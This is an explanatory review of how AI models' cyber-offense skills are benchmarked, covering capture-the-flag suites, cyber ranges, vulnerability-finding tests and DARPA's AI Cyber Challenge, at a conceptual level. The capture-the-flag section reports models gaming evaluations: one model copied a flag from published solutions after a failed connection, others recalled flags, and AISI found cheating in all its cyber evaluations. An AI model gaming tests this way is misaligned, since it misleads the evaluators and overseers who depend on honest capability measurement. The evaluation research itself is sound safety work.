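# Uneven AI performance across cyber offense subtasks

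## The parts of a cyberattack and how each is tested

A cyberattack is an attempt to make somebody else's computers do something their owner has forbidden, such as release private files. It usually takes many steps that call for different skills. For example, finding a mistake in a large body of code has little in common with moving through an office network undetected. Researchers have tested AI models on these steps since about 2023, sometimes separately and sometimes in a chain, and the same model can score near the top on one step and around the middle on another. A developer, regulator or security team with a good measurement of one skill therefore still has to guess at the rest.

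A subtask here means one part of a cyberattack that evaluators can test on its own. The invented example below shows how the subtasks fit together.

### One intrusion, start to finish

Suppose an attacker wants the customer list of a furniture company. The company has a public website, an office network, and a database server that nobody can reach directly from the internet.

The attacker starts with reconnaissance, which means working out what machines, services and weaknesses the target has. The attacker learns that the website's order-tracking page runs on a freely available program. The next step is to read that program's source code (the text its programmers wrote) in search of a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Eventually the attacker finds that the program uses a number from an uploaded file without checking it. If the software's maker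 does not yet know about the flaw, it is a zero-day. The attacker could instead have looked for a flaw that somebody had already published.

At this point the attacker only suspects a vulnerability. Confirming it takes a proof of concept, an input that triggers the vulnerability without giving the attacker control. In this example, it is a malformed file that crashes the order-tracking program. Crashing the program does not reveal the customer list, so the attacker also needs an exploit, a program or input that uses the vulnerability to gain something forbidden. Here, the exploit lets the attacker run commands on the web server. Turning a crash into control can be slow because modern systems have protections designed to make such flaws useless.

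The web server is now the attacker's foothold, the first machine or account they control inside the network. A restart can wipe out a foothold. Keeping access through restarts and password changes is a separate skill, called persistence. The attacker then does reconnaissance again, now from inside the network, finds a password left in a settings file, and uses it to log in to a second machine and then a third. This is called lateral movement. It ends at the database, where the attacker copies the customer list, which was the goal of the attack.

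Evasion, which means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools, can be needed at any stage of an attack. One easily detected scan on the first day could have ended the operation.

Professionals divide attacks more finely. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, groups them by tactic. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) lists twelve of these tactics, including credential access, privilege escalation (gaining higher rights on a machine) and exfiltration (getting data out). *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, from Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, treats finding new flaws, exploiting flaws, and recognising that a service has an already published flaw as three separate skills. It also points out that one skill can look entirely different in two settings. Reconnaissance, for example, has the same purpose from the internet as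 from inside a network, but the practical work differs. Two tests with the same label may therefore measure rather different things.

### What a test supplies and what it checks

Evaluators test different portions of the attack chain, and the types of test differ mainly in how much of the attack is already done when the model starts.

| Subtask | Type of test | What the model gets | What it must produce | Check for success |
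|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a flaw, in miniature | Capture-the-flag (CTF) task | A small target that certainly contains a flaw | A hidden string, the flag | The string matches |
| Finding a vulnerability | Code audit | Source code, with no hint of where a flaw lies | A flaw, with evidence that it is real | An automatic test of the evidence, or expert review |
| Writing a proof of concept | Proof-of-concept reproduction | Source code and a written description of a known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw | The flaw shows itself when the program runs on that input, often as a crash |
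| Writing an exploit | Exploit benchmark | An input that already triggers the flaw | A working exploit | The exploit runs code on the target |
| Reconnaissance, movement between machines, reaching the goal | Cyber range | An entry point or a foothold in a simulated network | Control of further machines | Marker files on each machine, or a count of completed steps |
| Keeping a foothold | Persistence benchmark | Limited access to one machine already under attack | Access that survives disruption | Access still works after the evaluator cancels the login or restarts the machine |
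| Evasion | Evasion task, or a cyber range with defences switched on | A target with working security tools | The usual goal, despite the tools | The usual marker, sometimes with a record of alerts |
| Any route from a set start to a set goal | Real off-the-shelf system | An ordinary product with no planted flaw | A security outcome fixed in advance | A hidden flag that only this outcome reveals |

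CTF tasks are the oldest of these tests and the easiest to grade. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes them as challenges in which a model must identify and exploit weaknesses to retrieve hidden flags. One flag can therefore depend on several subtasks, and a failure does not show which one the model got wrong.

Other benchmarks separate the steps. *BountyBench* has separate task types for detecting a new vulnerability, exploiting a specific one, and repairing one. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 1,507 real vulnerabilities. The model receives the code and a text description of a vulnerability and must produce a proof of concept. *ExploitGym* begins roughly where *CyberGym* stops. The model receives an input that triggers the vulnerability and must extend it, step by step, into a working exploit. The benchmark also varies the target's protections to isolate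 their effect.

A line or two of instructions can change which parts of an attack a test measures. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same web applications with three levels of help. At the lowest level, the model got only the application's address. The middle level added which pages contained flaws, and the highest added the type of each flaw. The lowest level therefore tests searching and exploiting together, while the highest tests mostly exploiting. The strongest system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold, went from 16.1% to 33.0% success with more concrete hints. To get credit for a database flaw, the model had to read out a random string planted in the database, and genuine flaws that weren't on the evaluators' list did not count.

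A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines on which a whole attack can be attempted, though some ranges start after the break-in. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes AISI's first ranges as small, undefended company networks in which the attacker already has initial access. In the furniture company example, the model would start on the web server. Liu and colleagues also score the break-in separately from the spread through the network.

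Tests on real products try to avoid supplying the answer in any form. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* fixes the system, the objective and the starting position, but leaves the route open. Another approach is to let a model search popular software and count the zero-days it finds. These finds are strong evidence of skill, but they are hard to compare across models because they depend on timing, luck and which software the operator picked. Makers of real products also patch flaws and publish them, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time. It treats a June run and a September run as not comparable.

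### Parts of an attack with thin coverage

The table makes coverage look more even than it is. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers, including 19 benchmarks, and classed eight of the benchmarks as CTF collections. A CTF task typically has a single preselected target and no active defences, so it does not test target selection or evasion. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from February, identifies two more omissions: chaining several exploits together, and command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs compromised machines.

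Persistence had much the same problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *CyberPersistBench* that most benchmarks stop at first access, and so count a connection that dies at the next restart the same as a lasting one. Like Liu and colleagues, they were introducing a benchmark to fill the gap they describe, which is some reason to discount their emphasis on it. But He and colleagues, who had no benchmark to promote, reached a similar view of defences and multi-machine attacks in their survey.

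Some of this is changing. The new *CyberPersistBench* has 203 core tasks, and several networks in *AgentCyberRange* contain antivirus software, decoy machines or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. But a model's score on these subtasks may depend on one team's idea of what a defended network looks like. Irregular's scheme includes social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, as a way into a network, but none of the test types in the table includes a person to trick.

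### What stands behind a score

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns, so a test score measures the model and scaffold together. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, ran one model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, in 13 open-source scaffolds on the same challenges. It scored 42 in one scaffold and 83 in another. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports up to 2.6-fold differences in performance depending on how scaffold and model are matched.

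The choice of scaffold can also make little difference. In the tasks set by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 kept its foothold 40.4% of the time in a plain scaffold and 43.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The second figure leaves out six tasks that Claude Code's safety policy blocked, and counting them as failures lowers it to 42.4%.

The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, which limits how long it can work. (A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word.) AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a hypothetical example in which a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. In AISI's own runs, success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, which would be roughly five points per doubling in the example. Small budgets reduce success most on long tasks.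 AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A failure under a small budget may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

Results also depend on how success is counted. The average success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The alternative is the share of tasks solved at least once. If a model gets three attempts at each of ten tasks, and solves two tasks every time and three others once, it succeeds in 9 of 30 attempts, an average of 30%. But it solves 5 of the 10 tasks at least once, which is 50%. In the hint-free web tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 averaged 16.1% over three attempts and found 28.2% of the flaws at least once.

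Converting the average success rate per attempt into the share of tasks solved at least once requires task-by-task results. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$, and an average of 16.1% would give about 41% over three attempts. The real figure is well below that because successes are concentrated on the same tasks. The model can find some flaws but never finds others, however often it tries. Papers also label the two measures inconsistently. Chen and colleagues use "pass@3" for tasks solved at least once in three attempts, while Liu and colleagues use it for both measures and add "Avg." or "Max". The share solved at least once matters more when an attacker can retry without consequences, and the average is the better guide when a failed attempt raises the alarm.

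Both measures usually score each task as all or nothing. He and colleagues point out that an agent that does everything except submit the flag gets the same zero as one that never started. One remedy is the progress rate, which *LLM agents security duality* (2026) defines as the fraction of predefined milestones completed. Evaluators use a similar measure on long cyber ranges.

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short network-attack tasks and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 100%. The test could not have shown a gain larger than six points, however much better the new model was. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its suite of short tasks partly for this reason. Without the cap, success rates are too high to estimate how long a task the models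 can handle.

A test can also be uninformative because every model scores close to zero, and scores can then jump to the top of the scale with newer models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and that both newer models solved in every completed run.

### Levels, gains and difficulty

Performance can be uneven in levels, when a model is better at one subtask than another, or in gains, when one subtask improves more than another. Judging what a model can do today depends mostly on levels, while using one subtask as an early signal for another depends on gains. If a model scores 80% on exploits and 30% on movement between machines, and its successor scores 90% and 40%, the levels are far apart in both models but the gains are identical. Somebody who tracked only exploits would have been right to expect movement to improve.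 If the successor had scored 95% and 30%, they would have been wrong. Something similar happened in Irregular's tests, where vulnerability research and exploitation went from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, while evasion went from 51% to 52%.

Levels are harder to establish than they look, because two percentages from tests of different difficulty cannot be compared directly. Suppose a model solves 70% of code-audit tasks that take an expert one hour, and 35% of range tasks that take an expert 20 hours. It does not follow that the model is twice as good at auditing. Swap in harder audits and the 70% falls, with the model unchanged. This happens even inside a single suite. On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had rated Easy and 30% of those rated Medium. (It also solved 39% of the Hard ones, so the ratings are themselves rough.)

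A common measure of difficulty would help in comparing tests, and the usual choice is the time a human expert needs. AISI gives this time for every task in its short suite, measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. It also warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard, so tasks that take people the same time may not be equally hard for a model. Comparing how several models rank on each test is safer, provided that scaffolds and budgets match, because it does not require the tests to be equally hard.

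## Capture-the-flag scores and what they leave out

CTF tasks began as puzzles for human competitions, which universities and companies still use to train and recruit security staff. Evaluators of AI adopted the format partly because many tasks already existed. CTF tasks are also the oldest of the tests, so they provide the longest record of how fast models have improved.

### How a suite is built

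The author of a CTF task sets up a small program, file or website with a flaw in it, and puts the flag where only somebody who exploits the flaw should find it. Most tasks fall into one of these categories:

- Web: a website with a flaw, such as one that lets a visitor read other people's data.
- Cryptography: a secret behind encryption that somebody has used badly.
- Reverse engineering: a finished program without its source code. The model has to work out what the program does.
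- Memory corruption (competitors call it "pwn"): a program that mishandles its own memory, so that a carefully chosen input can take control of it.
- Forensics: a disk image, a recording of network traffic or some other evidence, with the flag buried inside.
- Miscellaneous: everything else.

A total CTF score combines task categories that don't correspond to the parts of an attack. Web and memory-corruption tasks come closest to breaking into a system. Reverse engineering is mainly preparation, useful for finding flaws in software whose source code is secret, and forensics is mostly work for defenders after a break-in.

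Suites also have difficulty tiers. AISI's four tiers, which it defines in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, follow the experience that a person would need:

| Tier | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
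| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The counts are for a subset of 70 tasks that AISI keeps for comparisons with older models. The full suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026 and 96 by July. An overall average depends heavily on the mix of tiers, so AISI's scores for each tier are more informative. A model that solved every task in the two lower tiers, which go up to the level of a junior employee, and none above them would score 61% on the 70 tasks.

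### The expert tier in spring 2026

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023 and averaged 50% two years later. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had a 73% success rate on expert tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

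AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports expert-tier averages of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the first two is within the margin of error. Only the expert tier could still separate the best models, because GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the practitioner tier and every leading model had been fully solving the basic tasks since at least February 2026.

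All four percentages are consistent with a tier of 21 tasks attempted five times each, or 105 attempts in total. If that is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. The 95% margin of error on a score near 70% would then be roughly 9 points either way if all 105 attempts are independent, and roughly 19 points if a model either always or never solves a given task. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is harder to attribute to chance, particularly as both models presumably faced the same tasks. But the order of the top two models means very little. Mythos Preview's own score changed from 73% to 68.6% between the two reports, which is more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5.

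In July AISI added two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI found that the stronger one, GLM-5.2, did about as well in all four tiers as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI has focused on harder tests for the newest models. Its December results for GPT-6 Astra, for example, come from a cyber range.

### From success rates to time horizons

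A percentage from a fixed set of tasks is a poor measure of progress over several years, since it starts near zero and ends near 100. AISI therefore also converts its results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. The method has four steps:

1. AISI starts from the human expert's time for each task, measured or estimated.
2. Each model attempts the tasks in a simple scaffold, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt.
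3. From the successes and failures, AISI estimates the human time at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes.
4. AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons.

The curve has the form $T(t) = T_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$, where $T_0$ is the horizon at the start, $t$ is the time since then in months, and $d$ is the doubling time. A 16-minute horizon refers to the length of the task, not how long the model works. A model with that horizon would still complete some hour-long tasks, but less reliably. The horizon would have been longer if AISI had picked 50% reliability instead.

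In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months at 80%. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Some of the difference may come from the choice of starting date. The newer estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, while AISI's account of the eight-month trend goes back to early 2023. The newer estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn.

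Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but it is hard to tell by how much because the suite is too easy for them. To find the task length at which a model's success drops to 80%, AISI needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The data are therefore compatible with a horizon of 12 hours or of several days. AISI also has few measured human times for these six tasks, so even the lower end of that range is uncertain.

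GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks, yet it failed more than a quarter of its attempts on the expert tier. The expert tier may contain newer and harder tasks than the time-horizon analysis does. If the tasks are the same, then most of the ones GPT-5.5 fails take an expert less than eight hours, and the time an expert needs is a weak predictor of which tasks the model will fail. Either way, a time horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the model can do anything an expert can do in a day and a half.

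### OpenAI's jump from 27% to 76%

OpenAI runs its own CTF set, with challenges at high school, university and professional level. It rebuilt the set in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the rebuild added more recent competitions, balanced challenge types across difficulty levels and removed trivial tasks. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

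The score roughly tripled, rising 49 points in three months, but the newer model may not have known three times as much about hacking, for two reasons. First, if many tasks were just beyond the older model's ability, a modest improvement would solve a lot of them at once. Second, the newer model could work for longer. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to condense its working notes when it runs out of room, so that it can stay on one task for millions of tokens. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) also links the increase to models working longer on their own. A model that keeps working longer will find more flags even if it is no better at spotting flaws.

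Scores in the series are now nearing the maximum. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated high cybersecurity threat after capture the flag tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 88% on the professional-level challenges. The same model scored 52.4% on AISI's expert tier, so "professional" and "expert" are evidently different standards.

### Public suites, and flags without an attack

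Academic researchers mostly work with public suites. InterCode-CTF, from 2023, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a student competition, and GPT-4 solved 40 of them. Cybench followed with harder tasks. Both are now mainly of historical interest, but it is hard to say when they stopped being useful, because that depends on the set-up as well as the models. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues ran six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on these and two other public suites. The median model recovered the flag in 79% of its InterCode-CTF runs but only 36% of its Cybench runs. However, each attempt had a budget of just $3, and network failures kept the model from reaching the target in some runs on both suites.

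In one of the Cybench runs where the connection failed, Claude Opus 4.8 gave up on the target, found the organisers' published solution online and copied the flag from it. The grader counted this as a success.

Milner and colleagues checked how common such successes are by having AI judges review the record of every run and a human review the doubtful cases. Of 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% followed an attack that the model had carried out. In another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag by reasoning that a human reviewer accepted. The remaining 16.2% had no adequate support, usually because sloppy task design had left the flag exposed (151 cases). In 17 cases, the model recalled the flag or looked it up. Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags among the four suites, at 31.0%.

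Counting only executed attacks lowered every model's score by a similar amount, between 17% and 23%. Large differences between models therefore probably remain under this stricter count, but small ones may not, because the ranking of the six models changed noticeably (the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change).

Agents also score higher on old tasks than on new ones. Milner and colleagues cite *CTFusion* (2026), in which agents scored 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, a heavily reused public suite, and 6.3% on challenges from live competitions. Differences in difficulty could explain some of that gap, but adding web search nearly doubled an agent's score, and several of the extra flags came from published solutions. Models can take shortcuts on private suites too. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

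### Which categories led and which lagged

If skills differ between parts of an attack, some of the difference might show up between CTF categories. *CTFusion* reports NYU CTF Bench results by category for two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each in two scaffolds. The table below shows the range across the four combinations, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The task counts are calculated from the percentages.

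| Category | Tasks | Solved at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 20 | 4 to 8 | 20–40% |
| Web | 15 | 2 to 4 | 13–27% |
| Reverse engineering | 47 | 6 to 11 | 13–23% |
| Cryptography | 50 | 4 to 8 | 8–16% |
| Memory corruption | 34 | 2 to 4 | 6–12% |
| Forensics | 14 | 0 or 1 | 0–7% |

Web and reverse engineering scored highest among the named categories, and forensics scored lowest. But two more solved tasks would have moved forensics to the middle of the table, so its rank is weak evidence that AI is worse at forensics.

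Live competitions suggest a different order. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, followed the 2025–26 season as organisers of a university's competition programme. They report that AI succeeded first at cryptography, because the puzzles consist of text and code that a model can read directly. Web challenges came next, and that category was still changing in mid-2026. Memory corruption came last, because early models had trouble reading finished programs and attacking them required a debugger, a tool for stopping a program midway and looking inside. Scaffolds that let a model operate a debugger removed both obstacles, and AI then improved very quickly in this category. At the 2026 qualifiers of DiceCTF, a hard international competition, AI solved almost the whole memory-corruption set.

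This evidence is less rigorous than a benchmark. It comes from observing and competing in events and from three interviews, and in many cases a human team was working with the AI. Still, it conflicts with the table. Cryptography is supposedly the first category in which AI did well, yet GPT-4.1 solved at most 8 of 50 cryptography tasks. Macaulay and colleagues also say the benchmark literature shows early strength in forensics, where the models in *CTFusion* did worst.

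One explanation is that a task's familiarity matters more than its category. Macaulay and colleagues found the same split within each category they studied. AI easily handled standard attacks with many published explanations, but the tasks it still failed in mid-2026 included unusual mathematics in cryptography, flaws in the logic of one particular website, and the hardest attack on an operating system's core. They also note that models do surprisingly well at attacking web browsers, which is very hard for people but has a large public research literature. Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, which tested ten models on ten challenges and gave partial credit. The models did best on common challenge types and worst on tasks that needed nonstandard discovery or a long series of adjustments. The best model completed 35% of the checkpoints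 on average.

So the ranking of categories has not stayed the same across model generations, and a lagging category can catch up within one release. Reverse engineering may be a recent example. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt on SRE-Bench, which tests the skill separately, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecast that some part of hacking is safe from AI because models are bad at it today would have been wrong about memory corruption, which competitors had considered the safest category.

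### What real attacks add

Unlike a real attacker, a CTF player knows that the target contains a flaw and that the flag will confirm the right answer. Most code in a large product is sound, so a real attacker must decide where to look, when to give up, and whether a suspicious line is a genuine vulnerability. A model that follows 50 false leads before finding the right one gets full marks on a CTF task, but on a real product no flag would show which of the 51 was right. The size of the target may be less of an obstacle for models than for people, though. Macaulay and colleagues advise organisers against building challenges around large applications, because a model works through the code much faster than a human does.

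Real systems are also cluttered with abandoned accounts, broken services and thousands of irrelevant files, and an attacker can waste days on them. OpenAI admits that even its simulated networks contain fewer distractions than one that people have used for years, and a CTF task usually contains far fewer still. CTF targets also lack active defenders, and OpenAI says its CTF set does not measure skills such as phishing, hiding among normal activity and adapting to an opponent.

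The live competition Insomni'hack illustrates what a text-based test excludes. The top team used AI and solved 27 of the 30 challenges. The other three involved a file of about eight gigabytes that the AI tools couldn't take in, a video game on a physical console, and tricking the organisers in person.

The largest omission is probably the need to chain steps together. Milner and colleagues sorted every action in their runs by stage of attack. Information-gathering took up 52% of the steps and exploitation 15%. Less than 2% came after the exploit had worked, and most of those just read out the flag. The attacker of the furniture company still had half the job left at that stage.

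Small error rates compound over a long attack. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, with no chance to retry, it completes the whole attack in about 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes 72%. Models can often retry, so errors matter less in real attacks, but a test of single steps would barely distinguish the two models. AISI's July tests of open-weight models show how much results on short tasks and long attacks can differ. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on a 32-step network attack it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5.

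## Finding vulnerabilities in source code and running systems

Real software, unlike a CTF task, comes with no guarantee that there is a flaw to find, so somebody has to search for one. Researchers use the word "discovery" for three jobs that differ in how much of this searching the model has to do:

| Job | What the model gets | What counts as success | What happens to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
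| Spotting a flaw in an excerpt | One function or a few dozen lines of code | The right verdict, sometimes with the right reason | It lowers the score only if the test includes harmless code |
| Searching a codebase | A whole program, perhaps millions of lines | A finding that an automatic test or the program's maintainer confirms | Somebody has to investigate it |
| Reproducing a described flaw | The program and a short description of one flaw | A proof of concept that triggers the flaw | The program doesn't crash, and the model tries again |

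Scores can differ widely even between two tests of the same task. The best results that Zhuo and colleagues collected in early 2026 include 12.9% and 77.8% on two tests of flaw detection, and 28.9% on CyberGym, which tests flaw reproduction. The two detection scores differ more from each other than either does from the CyberGym score.

### Why false positives multiply in a large codebase

A false positive is a report of a flaw that isn't there. Two measures describe how well a tool copes. Recall is the share of real flaws that it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. Precision depends on how rare flaws are in the code as well as on the tool. If a share $\pi$ of all functions have a flaw, and a model flags a share $s$ of the flawed functions and a share $f$ of the sound ones, then

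$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

A model can do very well on code excerpts and still be of little use for searching a large program, unless something filters its reports, because flaws are much rarer in the program than in the test. Suppose a model flags 90% of flawed functions and 5% of sound ones. If half the functions in a test are flawed, about 95% of the model's reports are real. In a program with 100,000 functions and ten flaws, it produces 9 real reports and about 5,000 false ones, so less than 0.2% of its reports are real.

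Requiring a proof of concept is the best way to filter out false reports, since a crash is hard to dispute. But this also discards real flaws that the model can't write a proof of concept for, and many flaws, such as a missing permission check, never cause a crash.

### Reproducing a described flaw: CyberGym

Wang and colleagues took CyberGym's 1,507 vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of random inputs and checking for crashes. Nearly all the flaws are memory errors in C or C++ programs. A typical program has about 1,100 files and 390,000 lines. A typical description of a flaw has 24 words, and descriptions often include the flaw's type and approximate location. The model can submit inputs repeatedly and see how the program reacts.

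An input counts as a success only if it crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired version. This rule excludes unrelated crashes, but it also treats some real discoveries as failures. In the 2025 runs, 759 inputs crashed the repaired version as well. Wang and colleagues traced some of them to nine zero-days and others to 18 incomplete repairs.

GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws when given the description as well as the code, but only 3.5% with the code alone. The lower figure understates the model's general ability to find flaws because it counts only the intended ones.

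In 2025, the best full run on CyberGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, was by Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 17.9%. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% with minimal reasoning. Anthropic later reported scores, with one attempt per task, of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Larger budgets may explain part of the rise, since the 2025 runs stopped after 100 steps and cost about $2 per task. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, and Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) highlighted its CyberGym progress in June.

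At these levels, errors in the benchmark start to matter. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked the materials for every task and labelled 338 of them (22.4%) inconsistent. In 110 tasks, the description and the repair both point to a different defect from the one behind the reference crash. The 1,169 consistent tasks make up 77.6% of the benchmark, so a model that scores 83% must have passed at least 70 of the inconsistent ones. Those passes may reflect real skill, but they don't prove that the model reproduced the described flaw. A gap of a few points between two models near the top could easily come from such tasks.

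The same problem affects other kinds of flaw. In *PoC-Gym* (2026), which covers weaknesses such as code injection, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 17 proofs of concept that passed the runtime check. Only 8 of these also passed a later check that they had reached the known vulnerable code. For GPT-5, the count fell from 17 to 9.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that skill at reproducing vulnerabilities carries over to searching for them. They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the current code of 431 projects with no descriptions of vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to 7 confirmed zero-days, and GPT-5 caused 56, which led to 22. The model that was better at reproduction also found more zero-days, but the comparison covers only two models. The newer *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests searching directly, with 920 vulnerabilities that an agent must find, prove and repair.

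### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of searching for vulnerabilities was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams competed with systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the teams' code, the organisers' database and interviews with all seven finalists.

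#### Rules and scoring

Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. The winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), describes three unscored practice rounds. After these, the systems ran on their own for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 real projects, the largest with 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 challenges a flaw could be anywhere in the program, and in the other 32 it was in a recent change, which the system could see. The organisers planted 63 flaws and wrote most of them for the competition so that no model could have memorised them. Some challenges had no planted flaw.

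A system could earn points in four ways:

- 1 to 2 points for a proof of concept
- 3 to 6 points for a repair that removed the flaw and kept the program working
- 0.5 to 1 point for judging correctly whether an alert from a code-checking tool was real
- up to 7 points for grouping the evidence about one flaw correctly, or a loss of up to 7 for a wrong grouping

The value of a submission fell by half as the deadline approached. Inaccuracy also reduced a team's points on a challenge, by 6% if half its submissions were wrong and by 13% if 60% were wrong. Both figures fit a multiplier of $1-(1-r)^4$, where $r$ is the share of correct submissions, which makes the penalty almost zero at 90% accuracy. A team could therefore submit many more false reports than a real maintainer would tolerate and still lose few points.

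The scoring did not reward attacks. A proof of concept only had to make the program misbehave, and a repair was worth three times as much. The results are evidence about finding and patching flaws, but they don't show whether any system could have written an exploit.

#### How the entries combined language models with older tools

All seven teams used fuzzing. A modern fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new parts of the program and alters them further, but random changes rarely produce a valid PDF or get past a check on encoded text. Six teams therefore had a language model read the code and write small scripts that generated better starting inputs.

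Most teams also ran a second search led by a language model. The model and some tools that examine code without running it listed suspicious places. An agent then tried to write an input that would reach each place and trigger the suspected flaw, using a debugger to watch what happened. Five teams passed these inputs, including failed ones, to their fuzzers, in case a few random changes would make an input that had nearly worked cause a crash. Three also passed information from the fuzzers back to the model.

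Teams differed in how much they relied on AI models and how much on older tools. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, ran many independent methods side by side, including concolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would take the program down a chosen path. Trail of Bits used mid-priced models, and only for steps where older tools fell short. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mostly on fuzzing.

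#### Results of the 2025 final

| Team | Points for proofs of concept | Points for repairs | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

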